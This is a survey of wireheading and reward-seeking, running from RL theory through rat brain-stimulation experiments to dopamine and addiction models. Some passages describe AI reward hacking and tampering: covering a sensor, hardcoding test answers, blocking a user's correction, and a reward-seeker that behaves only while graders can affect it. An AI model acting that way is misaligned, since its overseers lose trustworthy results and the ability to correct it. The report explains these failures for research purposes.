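# Wireheading and persistent reward-seeking in reinforcement learning agents

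## Reward, value and the meaning of wireheading

Wireheading is a failure in which an agent obtains its reward directly, without doing the work its designers meant to reward. The term comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their own brains. In artificial intelligence, it applies to reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most of a number called the reward. The designers choose this number to stand for something they want, such as a clean floor, a won game or working code, but the program may find a way to raise the number without achieving what they want.

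Researchers have studied the problem in idealised mathematical agents, in small programs trained in toy worlds and, more recently, in language models. Three questions recur: whether an agent collects reward it has not earned, whether it wants reward, and whether wanting reward would lead it to harm anyone. Each needs its own answer, because a program can collect unearned reward without representing reward at all, and one that acts on beliefs about reward may still earn it honestly, at least while someone is checking its work.

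### Agents, rewards and values

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, divide the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent receives some description of the environment's current state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a description of the new state and a single number, the reward signal. The reward function is the rule or program that computes this number. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, whether someone wrote it or training produced it.

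An agent that always takes the largest immediate reward will often do badly later, so the agent's goal is to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards. In tasks that divide into episodes, such as separate plays of a game, the sum covers a finite number of steps. In a task that goes on indefinitely the sum could be infinite, so rewards are usually discounted, which means that each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The return is then r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ at 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones. A constant reward of 1 per step gives a return of 1/(1 − γ).

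The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including a robot's motors and sensors. The reward computation is also part of the environment, even if it runs on a chip inside the robot, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This boundary is a convention for setting up problems, and the hardware does not enforce it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that even an abstract reward, like the score in a board game, must be computed by a physical device, such as a sensor or a set of transistors. Wireheading is possible because an agent with a wide enough range of actions could reach that device.

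Most learning methods do not wait for the whole return to come in. They keep a value estimate, V(s), a running guess of the return to expect from state s, and correct it after every step. The simplest rule for doing so, which Sutton and Barto set out in the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward signal it received on the way. The sum r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the value of s, combining the reward just received with the discounted estimate of all later reward. Subtracting the old estimate V(s) gives the prediction error, which is positive if the step went better than expected, negative if it went worse, and zero if it went as expected. The step size α (alpha), a fraction up to 1, sets how much of the error is added to V(s), and the arrow means that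 the result replaces the old V(s).

Sutton and Barto illustrate the rule with a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive. After 25 minutes, the commuter is stuck in a traffic jam and expects the rest of the drive to take another 25. The commuter can use this new estimate to move the original one toward 50 minutes immediately, before getting home and finding out how long the drive actually took.

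The rule has no term for the outcome the designers wanted. A clean floor affects the learner only through r, and anything else that produces r affects it in the same way.

### A robot that covers its sensor

Amodei and colleagues illustrated several kinds of accident with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. They wrote that if the robot earns reward for an environment free of messes, it might disable its vision so that it doesn't find any.

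Suppose a cleaning robot's reward depends on a dirt sensor. People keep walking through the office, so the sensor always detects a little dirt during ordinary cleaning, and the robot earns 1 per step. It earns 2 for each step in which the sensor detects no dirt, and a sensor covered with a cloth never detects any. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, cleaning forever returns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while keeping the sensor covered forever returns 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.

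The first case is a robot that plans using an accurate model of the office, the sensor and the reward function. It calculates the return of each course of action and chooses the one with the highest return, so it covers the sensor without ever having tried it. It would do so even if fetching the cloth took six steps without any reward, since 0.9⁶ × 20 is about 10.6, which is more than the 10 it would get from cleaning. With a seventh step, the return would fall to 9.6 and the robot would keep cleaning. Once the cloth is within reach, delay only lowers the return. Cleaning for one more step and then covering the sensor returns 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, compared with 20 for covering it immediately.

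Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove the general version. They assume that a tampering action is available in every state, that it always yields the maximum reward, and that every honest action yields less than the maximum on average. Tampering then has a higher value than any honest action at every discount factor below 1, by at least the difference between the maximum reward and the highest average reward of any honest action. The algebra is short and hard to dispute, but the result depends on the assumptions, which would fail if the cloth slipped off or an engineer removed it.

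Suppose a robot does no planning and only applies the update rule, with α set to 0.5. Its estimate for cleaning has settled at 10, and its estimate for the covered state starts at 0. The first step under the cloth raises the estimate for the covered state to 1, the second to 1.95 and the third to about 2.85. Each step closes a twentieth of the remaining gap to 20. After 14 steps this estimate is higher than the one for cleaning, and from then on a robot that heads for the state with the higher estimate stays under the cloth. At 20 the prediction error is 2 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = 0. Learning stops there, but the robot stays under the cloth because the estimate does not fade.

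Both robots end up under the cloth, where an observer could not tell them apart, but they would behave differently under changed conditions. The learner has to come across the cloth by chance and stay under it for a while. If it started with a settled habit of cleaning and always took the option it rated highest, it would never discover the reward for being covered. The robots would also differ if the engineers rewrote the reward function so that a covered sensor earned nothing. The planner would remove the cloth as soon as it had this information. The learner's estimate for the covered state would have to decay from 20, by a twentieth at each step, so it would stay under the cloth for 14 steps without reward.

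Much of the older theory concerns agents that plan how to maximise reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised reinforcement learners, treats wireheading as "almost by definition" the most rational course for such an agent. That is hard to deny, but it applies to trained systems only if training produces agents of this kind. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes motives, describes a simpler process. A network might contain a circuit that makes grabbing more likely when trash is near. If grabbing then leads to high reward, training strengthens the circuit, and the system becomes disposed to grab trash without necessarily having any belief about reward. The essay allows that training could instead strengthen a motivation to do whatever the system believes will bring high reward. Researchers disagree over which outcome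 to expect.

Training can also produce different behavior from ideal planning. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave small agents in a grid world a reward for relieving artificial needs, and an action that reset those needs. An ideal planner would use the reset once or twice and then finish the task, because finishing earned more reward. Most agents trained with a standard algorithm never learned the task.

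### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

Amodei and colleagues used "reward hacking" for any case in which an easy solution formally maximises the objective but perverts the designer's intent, and described it as a generalisation of wireheading. Most of the causes they list are mundane. For example, a robot rewarded for using more bleach, on the theory that busy cleaners use more, might pour bleach down the drain. The last cause they list is wireheading, in which an agent interferes with the physical device that computes its reward. A board-game player might do this by tampering with the sensor that counts the score. They thought this form of reward hacking especially difficult to avoid, and especially worrying when a human is part of the device.

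The best-known real example of reward hacking involves no interference of this kind. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The scoring worked as written, but the people who trained the agent had mistakenly treated points as a measure of racing. DeepMind (2020) later used the example to show how extra rewards for hitting things along the way can change which policy is optimal.

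*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, which excludes merely gaming a badly chosen reward function. An agent can tamper with the reward function, by altering the program, its output or the human feedback that trains it, or with the information that the reward function receives. The cloth over the sensor is an example of the second kind, because the program still runs as written but receives a false report about the floor. Africa and Ting argue that gaming calls for a better objective, whereas tampering calls for a system in which the agent cannot get control of its reward signal.

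Authors do not agree on how much of this to call wireheading. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares agents with the rats and finds a precise analogy only in agents that have a reward signal. Everitt and colleagues note that the word is commonly used for tampering with the reward program or its output. *AIXIjs* extends it to an agent that takes over its sensors, and Africa and Ting extend it to any manipulation of the measurement process. Metoyer applies it to the reset action, which changes only what the reward function reads, and uses "farming" for exploiting a cycle of rewards in the world, such as repeatedly dropping a key and picking it up because each pick-up earns reward. By that definition, the boat was farming. Amodei and colleagues are not quite consistent. They list tampering with the score sensor as wireheading but place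 the robot that closes its eyes under imperfect observation.

From here on, *reward hacking* means gaining high reward by actions the designers did not intend, whatever the motive. *Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that computes or delivers the reward, including its inputs. *Wireheading* is tampering in which the agent gives itself reward directly, so that the reward no longer depends on the task. The robot under the cloth does all three, while the boat only hacks its reward. An agent can also tamper without wireheading. Everitt and colleagues discuss an agent meant to learn from its user whether to gather rocks or diamonds. If such an agent fixed its reward function on rocks and blocked the user's correction, it would have tampered, but it would still have to gather rocks to earn reward.

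The boundary between hacking and tampering is not sharp. Amodei and colleagues also imagine the robot covering messes with material it cannot see through. Covering one stain with a sheet looks like hacking because it alters only the floor, while covering the lens with a cloth looks like tampering because it interferes with the sensor, but there is no exact point between these cases where one becomes the other.

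### Reward-seeking

An agent is reward-seeking if it chooses actions because of its beliefs about what will earn reward. The term describes why an agent acts, whereas all the terms above describe what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking in language models as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A grader here is whatever scores the model's output, which may be a reward model in training, an evaluation script in testing or a monitor watching the model at work. On this account, the degree of reward-seeking can vary with the setting, so the same model might reason about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

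People often confuse this with reward hacking. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), one of that paper's co-authors, uses four cases to separate the two. In three of them, a model writes code that must pass automatic tests, and it could cheat by hardcoding, which means writing a program that just returns the answers the tests look for.

| | Hacks the reward | Does not hack |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks reward** | The model sees that it could hardcode the answers, concludes that this would earn more reward, and does it. | The model sees the same shortcut, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and refrains. |
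| **Does not seek reward** | The CoastRunners boat circles in its lagoon. | The model solves the task as intended and never considers what would score well. |

Meinke argues that the boat cannot be seeking reward because it has no concept of the thing that scores it. Language models can also hack without reasoning about the reward process. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a model that has picked up the habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped. The sensor-covering robot could belong in either of the left-hand cells. It seeks reward by construction if it is a planner, but if it is a learner, it has only a number attached to the covered state and no representation of a sensor, a program or a payment. That number is at most a very minimal belief about reward.

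The two right-hand cells are harder to tell apart because the behaviour in them is the same. One model may do honest work because it expects a check, and another because its user asked for it. They produce identical code as long as the check rewards what the user wants, and would behave differently only if they believed that the grader was absent, was easy to fool, or rewarded something else.

Definitions of reward-seeking also vary. Meinke's requires active reasoning about reward, while Højmark and colleagues count any behaviour that depends on beliefs about the grader, whether or not the model states them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* starts from a narrower case, the "classic" reward-seeker, which wants high reward on the current episode. Meinke sometimes prefers the term "score-seeking", because a model may be trying to please an imagined overseer without thinking about training.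 From here on, this report uses "reward-seeking" in the broad sense of acting on beliefs about what earns reward. This covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake, which Højmark and colleagues call a terminal reward-seeker, and an instrumental one that pursues approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. Both follow the grader while oversight lasts, but an instrumental reward-seeker loses its reason to do so once graders can no longer affect the outcomes it cares about.

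## Electrodes in the reward system, 1954 to 1986

The experiments behind the word "wireheading" began partly by accident at McGill University in Montreal. In a 1956 magazine article, excerpted on HedWeb's *James Olds*, James Olds wrote that he and Peter Milner had originally planned to explore a region of the midbrain that controls sleep. They put a rat with an implanted electrode in an open enclosure and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds noticed that the rat kept going back to the place where it had received the last shock. In further tests, a rat in a box could switch on the current itself. Olds and Milner published their results in 1954.

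### How hard the rats worked

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviewed the first years of this work. When a rat stepped on a pedal, current flowed through fine wires deep in its brain for at most half a second. The rat had to let go and press again to get more, and it received no other reward for pressing. If the pedal did nothing, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because it was in the way when the animal looked out of the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. If the current was rewarding, the rat pressed 200 times or more in the first hour.

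The rate of pressing depended on where the electrode ended. The highest rates, up to 7,000 presses an hour, came from a site in the midbrain. In the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger and thirst, electrodes at the back often produced about 5,000 presses an hour, and those at the front produced 400 to 1,100. Electrodes at the front of the forebrain produced about 200. In an early survey of 76 electrodes, 36 made rats seek more stimulation, 11 made them avoid the pedal, and 29 had no effect on motivation.

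Olds thought these results undermined the standard theory that a reward is only relief from a drive such as hunger or pain. Under that theory, an animal should act to reduce strong stimulation of its nervous system, but these rats worked to increase it.

Olds used a maze to answer the possible objection that the rats did not seek the current and had merely developed a compulsion to press from being shut in a small box with a pedal. Hungry rats that ran the maze for stimulation ended up as fast as hungry rats that ran it for food. The rats running for stimulation took over 100 seconds on their first run of the first day and 12 seconds on their first run of the fourth, before they had received any current that day, so they must have remembered what was at the end. A learned value estimate for the end of the maze would be enough to explain this, even if the rats had no idea what the current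 was.

The rats also put up with pain for stimulation. In another apparatus, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to reach a second lever for three more. Well-fed rats crossed for stimulation at shock levels that kept rats deprived of food for 24 hours from crossing to eat. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a more recent review, reports that one macaque gripped the control so tightly that the experimenter could not pry it loose, and that a mechanic later rigged up an aircraft landing-gear motor to pull it away. The story is unpublished and second-hand, but it fits what Olds measured in rats.

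Whether the rats became satiated also depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down. One of them pressed 1,000 times when it had access for an hour a day, and still only 1,000 times when it had access all day.

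At some sites rats pressed the lever more when they were hungry, and at others when they had higher levels of male sex hormones. Olds took this as evidence that the current excited cells that normally respond to food or sex. If so, the electrode produced part of the effect of eating without any food, and later writers on AI took up this feature of the experiments.

### Stimulation or food

Some rats that could press a lever to stimulate their own brains starved themselves, but only under particular conditions, which the popular version of the story leaves out. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats a limited time each day to press for either food or stimulation, and some chose stimulation to the point of starvation. The same year, Spies found that rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus preferred stimulation to food even after long food deprivation, while rats with rewarding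 electrodes elsewhere did not.

Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested how general the effect was. They implanted electrodes in 22 rats and continued with the 16 that pressed often enough. These rats first learned to press a lever for water in daily half-hour sessions. Then, for four days, the experimenters switched on a second lever that delivered stimulation. They later repeated the procedure with food. Eight rats almost completely neglected both water and food, and the other eight kept pressing for both at a steady rate. A rat that spent its session on stimulation could not make up the missed water or food later in the day.

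Researchers disagreed about why a hungry animal would do this. Spies had proposed that the current triggered the brain's own signal that the animal had eaten, so the rat stopped feeling hungry. To test this, Rossi and Stutz recorded each rat's pattern of stimulation on magnetic tape and played it back while only the food or water lever worked. The rats received the same current without pressing for it, and they kept working for food and water. This suggests that they had still been hungry and thirsty but had preferred the stimulation.

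Seven of the eight rats that deprived themselves of food had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres running through the hypothalamus, and the eighth had one in a nearby part of the midbrain. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle. The rats that deprived themselves had also pressed faster for stimulation from the start, so Rossi and Stutz could not tell whether the electrode's location mattered or only the strength of the reward. Either way, when stimulation and food competed for a short period, only a strong enough reward could displace food, although the rats would also work for weaker ones.

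### What patients did and what they felt

In the 1950s Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in the brains of institutionalized patients with epilepsy, schizophrenia, depression and other conditions. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, Heath first aimed to find where in the brain these disorders arose and perhaps to cure them by stimulation. In 1963 his group published an experiment, adapted from the animal studies, on a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia. They placed electrodes in eight parts of his brain, gave him a lever and a button, and varied which electrode each control switched on.

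Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"*, point out that the published report never states that the man agreed to the experiment or understood its purpose. They consider the experiment a clear case of mind control, which they define as deliberately changing someone's behaviour through brain stimulation without their consent. They think the researchers acted out of curiosity, and that the lack of malice does not excuse them.

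Heath's best-known patient, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and a history of hospital stays for suicidal depression. Heath used the stimulation to try to make him heterosexual, and brought in a prostitute to have sex with him. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) describes B-19 as consenting but places the study among the more distasteful episodes of conversion therapy. The BBC's *The science of addiction* calls the study "shabby and shameful". B-19's consent is hard to assess because he was Heath's psychiatric patient.

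B-19 pressed his button more than 1,000 times in a session and protested when the researchers took it away. Accounts differ on whether he enjoyed the stimulation. Heath wrote that B-19 felt pleasure, alertness and warmth, along with sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate. The BBC reports that Heath expected to hear words like "fantastic" but did not, and concludes that B-19 seemed not to enjoy the experience at all. Heath's description does not support so strong a conclusion, although it is his summary rather than a record of what B-19 said.

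*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) described a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. Soon after the operation she found that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she ran the electrode continuously at three-quarters of full power and added short bursts at the maximum. She became sexually aroused but did not reach orgasm.

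At the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. The case report, which Mind Hacks quotes at length, describes a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She kept using the stimulator despite episodes of abnormal heart rhythm, and often tampered with it to increase the current. She sometimes begged others to limit her access, but each time soon demanded the stimulator back. In the clinic she described erotic sensations mixed with anxiety, along with extreme thirst and alternating feelings of heat and cold. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people could become addicted to deep brain stimulation, which one case can establish, though it can't show how common such addiction is.

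### "Wanting" without "liking"

Olds at first assumed that the rats pressed because the current gave them pleasure. In his final publication, published in 1977, the year after he died, he wrote that it was still an open question whether rewards had anything like pleasure in common. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, of the University of Michigan, have since argued that much of this stimulation increases the urge to obtain something without making it more enjoyable.

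Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks to separate them from conscious feelings. "Wanting" is a pull toward a reward or a cue that predicts it, and "liking" is the brain's pleasure reaction when the reward arrives. The two usually occur together. "Wanting" can also conflict with ordinary desires, which are based on what a person believes and plans. The woman who asked for help to keep away from her stimulator and then demanded it back may be an example.

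*Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) found that every rat that ate when the experimenters stimulated its hypothalamus would also stimulate itself at a high rate. The current might have been making food taste better. Rats cannot report pleasure, so Berridge judged it from their faces. A rat licks its lips when it tastes something sweet, and opens its mouth and shakes its head when it tastes something bitter. In 1991 he and Elliot Valenstein compared rats' reactions to sugar with the current on and off. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* recounts that the stimulated rats ate more than four times as much but showed no more pleasure at the taste, and if anything showed more disgust.

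This experiment measured the rats' liking for sugar, so the current could still have produced its own pleasure. Other evidence that wanting and liking are separate comes from dopamine, a chemical messenger that such electrodes often release and that also has a role in learning. The BBC reports that in Berridge's experiments, rats without dopamine stopped seeking sweet food but showed normal pleasure when someone put it in their mouths. Extra dopamine made rats eat much more with no apparent increase in liking. In another test, rats with an activated dopamine system kept returning to sniff and touch a metal rod that gave them electric shocks, which an ordinary rat learns to avoid after one or two touches. The rats probably got no pleasure from the rod.

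In a human study cited by Berridge, people addicted to cocaine worked for doses too small for them to feel, and chose those doses over salt water. This shows that people will work for a reward without consciously enjoying it, although it does not rule out a pleasure reaction they were unaware of.

Berridge and Robinson base their theory of addiction on the distinction between "wanting" and liking. They argue that repeated drug use makes the "wanting" system more sensitive while liking stays the same or falls. The theory is still disputed for some drugs. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) discuss brain scans in which heroin gave dependent users a high without any measurable rise in dopamine. They reply that the scans are insensitive and that other studies did find a rise with similar drugs. The heroin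 result is awkward for their theory, but it is also what one would expect if dopamine does not produce pleasure.

A pleasure machine is a hypothetical device that would make its user blissfully happy by stimulating the brain. Constant use would not show that the machine worked, because one that produced "wanting" without pleasure would be just as hard to stop using. Some electrodes may still give real pleasure. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of a "morphine like" sensation that he got by switching his stimulator on and off.

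The distinction between "wanting" and "liking" also affects what the rat experiments can show about artificial agents. Reward-seeking, as defined earlier, depends on beliefs about what earns reward, but "wanting" does not. Thousands of lever presses an hour are therefore good evidence that a reward can dominate a rat's behaviour, but weak evidence that the rat is pursuing reward as a goal. The basic update rule of reinforcement learning changes what an agent does whether or not the agent enjoys anything, and no part of the rule corresponds to "liking".

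### From science fiction to AI

The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction and is usually credited to Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy", first published in 1969 as "The Organleggers". In Niven's fiction, a wirehead is a person with a brain implant, called a droud, that sends current to the pleasure centres. Wireheads usually die because they stop looking after themselves. Niven explains the habit by referring to rats that pressed a lever and ignored food until they died, and his stories may have helped spread this simplified version of the experiments.

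Writers on AI had taken up the word by the early 2010s, when Hibbard compared artificial agents with the rats. The comparison leaves out a step, because Olds installed the electrode and connected the pedal himself. A rat only had to discover that pressing was rewarding. An AI system would usually also have to discover how to interfere with the process that computes its reward, as the cleaning robot does when it covers its sensor. The closest case here is that of the woman who tampered with her stimulator to get a stronger current.

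## Dopamine as a prediction error, and models of compulsion, since 1997

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued that dopamine cells signal the prediction error that drives learning, rather than reward itself. By the mid-1990s, plenty of evidence linked dopamine to reward, and all of it would make sense if the cells simply signalled reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects, rats press bars to stimulate the pathways that dopamine cells use, and drugs that block dopamine make animals slower to learn to press a bar for food.

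### Responses to surprise

The evidence came from recordings of single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of awake monkeys. Between 55 and 80 percent of the cells fired a short burst when a monkey touched a morsel of apple or received a little juice in its mouth, and the burst was much the same for both. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not cause this burst.

A monkey then learned to touch a lever for juice when a small light came on. At first the cells fired after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer when the juice arrived. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells' firing dropped below its resting rate when the juice was due. This was more than a second after the light, with no cue in between to mark the time, so the brain must have been keeping track of when to expect the juice.

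Schultz and colleagues recognised this pattern from the temporal-difference rule for updating value estimates. Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and juice worth 1 follows one step later. The discount factor γ is 1, the step size α is 0.5, and the light's value starts at 0. The moment before the light always has a value of 0, because the monkey cannot tell that the light is coming. The error when the light comes on therefore equals the light's current value. The error when the juice arrives is 1 minus that value, and the update adds half of this error to the light's value.

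| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when juice is due | Light's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| 11, no juice | 0.999 | −0.999 | 0.5 |

Over the first ten trials the error moves from the juice to the light, as the bursts did in the monkeys. The missing juice on trial 11 produces a negative error, which corresponds to the pause in firing.

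A real delay lasts many steps, so the full model treats the light as a series of signals, one for each step since it came on, and each signal has its own weight. This lets the model learn when the juice is due. Schultz and colleagues wrote that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents such delays. They predicted that after training with one light, then a second light, then juice, the cells would respond only to the first light and would pause if the second failed to appear.

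The theory also explains an older finding called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The model adds the predictions from the two cues. The light already predicts the whole reward, so the error is zero and the sound's weight stays at zero.

### Switching the cells on

Recordings alone cannot show that the bursts cause learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested whether they do with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can activate them. Rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water was available at a port. The researchers then added a visual cue to the sound, under conditions that would normally prevent the rats from learning about the cue. In one group,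 they activated the dopamine neurons for a second each time the sugar water arrived, because an expected reward normally leaves these neurons quiet. A second group received the same stimulation between trials, and a third received the laser light but had no light-sensitive neurons.

When the visual cue later appeared by itself, the rats that had received stimulation with the sugar spent more time at the port on the first trial than either of the other groups. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. To test whether the stimulation had simply made the sugar more attractive, the researchers paired stimulation with one of two flavours that rats liked equally. The rats' preferences did not change.

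Another experiment replaced the sugar with plain water. Most rats soon lost interest, but those that received stimulation along with the water kept coming to the port. The next day, without stimulation, they still went to it faster than the other rats. The stimulation had acted as an artificial error signal and partly sustained the behaviour after the reward was gone.

*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports similar evidence from monkeys. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, they came to prefer a picture followed by juice and dopamine stimulation to one followed by juice alone.

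These experiments show that dopamine bursts can drive learning, but not what the animals learn. A rat might go to the port because the cue has acquired value, or because the cue makes it expect sugar. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments designed to distinguish these explanations. When a cue was paired with dopamine stimulation, the rats learned to associate it with whatever came next, even if that was another cue without value. The cue paired with stimulation did not acquire value of its own.

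### A surge that learning cannot cancel

In the standard theory, learning stops once a reward is fully predicted. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), considered what would happen if a drug raised dopamine directly, however well the user predicted its effects. His model adds a drug-induced surge, D, to the prediction error δ (delta):

δ = max{r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D}

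The error is whichever of the two terms in the braces is larger, so it can never fall below D.

Suppose a natural reward of 1 ends an episode and α is 0.5. The value of the state leading to the reward rises to 0.5, then 0.75, and settles at 1. Now suppose a drug gives the same reward of 1 plus a surge of 0.1. Over the first five uses, the value rises to 0.55, 0.83, 0.96, 1.03 and 1.08. By then the error has reached its minimum of 0.1, so every further use adds 0.05 to the value, without limit. The value is about 2.1 after 25 uses and 5.8 after 100.

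This result depends on the minimum. If the surge were just added to the ordinary error, the value would settle at 1.1 and the drug would be a slightly better reward.

This differs from the cleaning robot that covers its sensor, whose estimate of 20 for the covered state was correct because staying there returned 20. The agent in Redish's model ends up with an estimate of 5.8 for something that gives a reward of 1, and it will turn down larger rewards to get it. Redish called this inherently irrational, in contrast to economic theories in which addicts maximise their own utility. The agent is a poor example of a reward maximiser, since it ends up with less reward than it could have had.

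The model fits several facts about addiction. In Redish's simulations, the size of the alternative reward affected whether an agent chose the drug, but this effect weakened the longer the agent had been using. He suggested that this might explain why paying people to stay off cocaine partly works. Simulated drug use also fell as the cost rose, but only about half as steeply as the pursuit of natural rewards. The model implies that experienced users should have two dopamine responses, one to the cue and one to the drug, and other researchers had already found both in rats trained on cocaine.

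It also implies that blocking should not occur with cocaine, because the surge always leaves an error to learn from. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*. Rats gave themselves cocaine by poking their noses into a hole, and for one group a tone accompanied each injection. Both groups then received a tone and a light with each injection. Rats new to the tone would later press a lever to turn on the light, but rats already trained with the tone would not. The earlier training had blocked conditioning to the light, contrary to the prediction.

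This result is evidence against a prediction error that never goes away, at least for cocaine. It fits less easily with Steinberg's finding that dopamine stimulation can undo blocking. Timing may explain the difference, since a laser produces a sharp burst of dopamine at a chosen moment while cocaine raises dopamine more slowly, but the experiments did not compare the two directly.

Redish thought it highly unlikely that values grow without limit, because the brain adapts to repeated drug use. His simulations in which each use reduced the effect of dopamine by 1 percent gave similar behaviour with finite values. In the example above, the value would level off at about 5.75. Another difficulty is that dopamine may matter more at the start of addiction than later. *The Mechanistic Classification of Addictive Drugs* (2006) notes that all addictive drugs raise dopamine, but that researchers think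 addiction is largely independent of dopamine once compulsive use is established.

### Mice that endured shocks

Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, calls the definition of addiction elusive. Experimenters often study one part of it, compulsion, which they measure by whether an animal keeps taking a reward despite punishment. Drugs such as cocaine affect several chemical messengers, so Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, tested whether activating dopamine neurons alone could produce compulsion. They let mice press a lever to activate their own dopamine neurons with a laser.

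The mice were soon reaching the limit of 80 stimulations a session in less than an hour. They pressed less after an injection of cocaine, which suggests that the drug and the laser act on the same circuits. A month after training ended, mice still pressed the lever for the cue light that had accompanied the laser, although the laser no longer came on.

The researchers then added a mild electric shock to the feet on every third stimulation. Of 34 mice, 23 (68 percent) carried on almost as before, ten cut their use by more than 80 percent, and one fell in between. Of 22 mice working for cocaine, five (23 percent) carried on. None of the 13 mice working for sugar did, partly because the researchers had chosen a shock strong enough to stop mice from working for it.

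Pascoli and colleagues suggested that direct stimulation may be much more addictive than any drug. The difference between 68 and 23 percent is large, but it might depend on the cocaine dose and on how quickly each reward took effect.

The mice that resisted punishment had not pressed more during training or worked harder for the laser, and they were no less sensitive to pain. But by the end of training they were already making more useless presses in the few seconds between earning a stimulation and receiving it, which the researchers took as a sign of impulsivity.

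Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in decision-making, were also more excitable in the resistant mice. In another group of 16 mice, five carried on despite the shocks when the researchers suppressed this region, compared with 14 when they did not.

A second study, *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (Pascoli et al., 2018), traced the effect to connections from this region to the dorsal striatum, which helps control voluntary action. The connections were stronger in the 60 percent of mice that persevered despite punishment (Nature News, *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified*, 2018). Weakening them made persevering mice less willing to risk a shock. Strengthening them in mice that had given up made those mice persevere. Both changes lasted six days.

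These manipulations are good evidence that the connections cause persistence, but they do not explain why the connections grew stronger in only some of the mice, even though all the mice had similar genes and received about the same amount of stimulation. Redish's equation would assign the lever the same value for any two mice with the same history, so something else must account for the difference.

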